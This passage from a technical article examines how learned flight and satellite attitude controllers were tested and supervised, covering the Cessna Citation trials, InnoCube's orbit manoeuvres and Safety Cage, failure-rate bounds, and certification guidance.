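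$$\omega t+\tfrac12 a t^2+\frac{(\omega+at)^2}{2a}\le 40^\circ$$

With no delay, the supervisor can wait until the satellite turns at 8° per second before switching to the backup. With a delay of two seconds, it has to switch at 5.1° per second. In orbit, the wheels took up to about 20 seconds to respond. If the backup had to start them first while the satellite coasted, the limit would be 1.9° per second. If the supervisor relies on one of the detectors from the previous section, $t$ has to include the detector's delay.

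No threshold helps if the backup lacks the means to recover. InnoCube's operators limited the wheels on the two hardest axes to 1,500 revolutions per minute. At that limit, a wheel that starts from rest can absorb a rotation of about 12° per second, so no controller could stop a faster tumble, such as one caused by a collision, with the wheels alone. The backup can also fail together with the learned controller if both depend on the same faulty sensor or estimate. In *REFLEX*, bad velocity estimates led to crashes after handover.

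InnoCube has a simpler supervisor, the Safety Cage, which shuts the controller down instead of replacing it. If a measurement exceeds its limit, for example 20° per second about any axis, the satellite stops commanding its actuators and later turns off the wheels. Djebko and colleagues could choose this design because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and gets enough power even while tumbling. An aircraft has no equivalent safe state. No experiment triggered the Safety Cage, so the flights showed that it does not interfere with normal manoeuvres but did not test a shutdown.

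### The Cessna Citation trials

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, give a fuller account of the business-jet trials mentioned in the first section and add 15 trials from December 2023. The controller follows commanded pitch and roll rates. From the local linear model that it identifies in flight, it estimates the future cost as a quadratic function,

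$$\hat V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}P\,x$$

where $P$ is a matrix of coefficients that the program learns during the flight. The discount factor is only 0.4, so the estimate covers less than two steps, or under a tenth of a second at the 20 training updates per second that the program makes.

Before the flights, Konatala and colleagues wrote 15 requirements and checked 11. The other four concern turbulence, response quality (such as overshoot), engine failures and how the aircraft feels to a pilot. Simulations at three airspeeds showed larger tracking errors at lower speeds, so the team made the penalty for an error depend on the pressure of the oncoming air. They also changed the program's main settings by up to 10% and found that performance changed smoothly.

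The team then used a genetic algorithm, which generates new candidates from the most damaging ones so far, to search for the version of the aircraft that the controller handled worst. The search could vary the mass distribution, the aerodynamic coefficients and the effect of the control surfaces, mostly by no more than 10%. A second program retuned the controller for that worst case. Such a search can reveal a weakness, but it doesn't estimate the probability of failure, and it can't find problems outside the chosen ranges. The team had planned to test the flight computer with a simulated aircraft but could not connect the aircraft model, so they went from software simulations to ground tests on the real aircraft.

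In flight, the controller met the specification in 29 of 36 trials.

| Trials | Number | Missed the specification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 |
| December 2023, flaps and landing gear set beforehand | 9 | 0 |
| December 2023, landing gear or flaps (to 15°) moved during learning | 4 | 0 |
| December 2023, flaps moved to 40° and back during learning | 2 | 2 |

The improvement after 2022 is clear, though the longest run of successes, 22 trials, would only support an upper bound of about 14% on the failure rate. Even that bound is too low, because the run was picked out afterwards as the best. The two failures in December are more informative. When the crew extended the flaps to 40° before learning began, the controller coped in both trials, with slight oscillations. When the flaps moved that far during learning, it missed the specification both times. Two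 trials are very few, but this was the largest change of dynamics that the team tried in mid-flight.

The aircraft flew at 91 to 106 metres per second and at altitudes between 2,000 and 3,650 metres, with commanded roll rates of only a few degrees per second. Konatala and colleagues say that the controller can't handle large changes in airspeed or altitude. They want to prevent loss of control, which can involve unusual attitudes, but no trial deliberately began in one. The trials also provide little evidence about neural critics at large attitudes, because this value function has a fixed quadratic form and the program fits it to the aircraft's current behaviour. It therefore never has to extrapolate from level flight to an upset, as a neural critic trained in advance would. The trials show that a controller that learns in flight can go through much of the testing that engineers use for conventional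 controllers.

### InnoCube in orbit

The satellite InnoCube made its first turn under a learned controller on 30 October 2025 (University of Würzburg, *World Premiere in Space*, 2025). An earlier European project, HOPAS, planned to have a learned program adjust a PID controller's commands on the satellite OPS-SAT, but the complete system ran only in simulation and on the ground.

Djebko and colleagues report 15 manoeuvres with the final version of InnoCube's controller, all in December 2025. Their most varied series, on 15 December, included an attitude error of 180°, the largest possible. The angles can be calculated from the published quaternions.

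| Attitude error at the start | Time to settle |
|---|---|
| 50° | 98 s |
| 139° | 78 s |
| 179° | 102 s |
| 120° | 52 s |
| 162° | 124 s |
| 180° | 66 s |

The satellite came within 1° of its target on every axis in all 15 manoeuvres. Most started almost at rest, so they tested large angles but not fast tumbles. In the fastest reported start, on 13 December, the satellite was 116° off target and rotating at 6.2° per second about one axis, slightly faster than the 5° per second used in training. It settled in 58 seconds. By the $3/n$ rule, 15 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20%, and six of the 15 were repetitions of the same turn.

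In those six repetitions, the turn took between 44 and 96 seconds in orbit, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. The wheels sometimes did not respond near zero speed, an effect the simulator had left out. The satellite's ordinary PD controller reached the 1° band in only 5 of 13 manoeuvres. However, its designers had only needed it to be accurate to within 17°, so the comparison provides little evidence of how good a well-tuned PD controller would be.

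The reported accuracy is relative to the satellite's own gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker, so it worked out its attitude by adding up the rotation its gyroscopes measured. A leftover gyroscope error of 0.02° per second would turn the satellite 2° away from its true target in 100 seconds without appearing in the results.

No critic ran during any of these flights, so they are evidence that an actor can handle large attitude errors from near rest, but they do not test its critic's predictions. Djebko and colleagues have published the telemetry, recorded every two seconds. If they also saved the critic from training, they could compute its predictions along the recorded turns and compare them with the rewards that followed. They would have to fill in the seconds between recordings, but this would be the first such comparison with data from orbit.

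### Official guidance

The Safety Cage follows a proposal in the 2024 machine learning handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common standards for European space projects. Djebko and colleagues first listed the ways the satellite could fail and how serious each failure would be. They then set limits on wheel speed, wheel torque and the length of an experiment, so that even a badly faulty controller could do only limited harm.

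Guidance for aircraft was further from covering learned controllers. Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in the national airspace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published guidance on machine learning that March, but it covered only systems that assist people or work with them, not controllers that fly by themselves. The obstacles to certification that Konatala and colleagues list include missing specifications, the difficulty of proving stability and a lack of effective monitoring tools.

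The Citation team could use established tools to generate code that complies with DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. It concerns whether software correctly implements its requirements. A program can implement a neural network correctly and still command the wrong torque in a tumble, because the error is in the trained weights.
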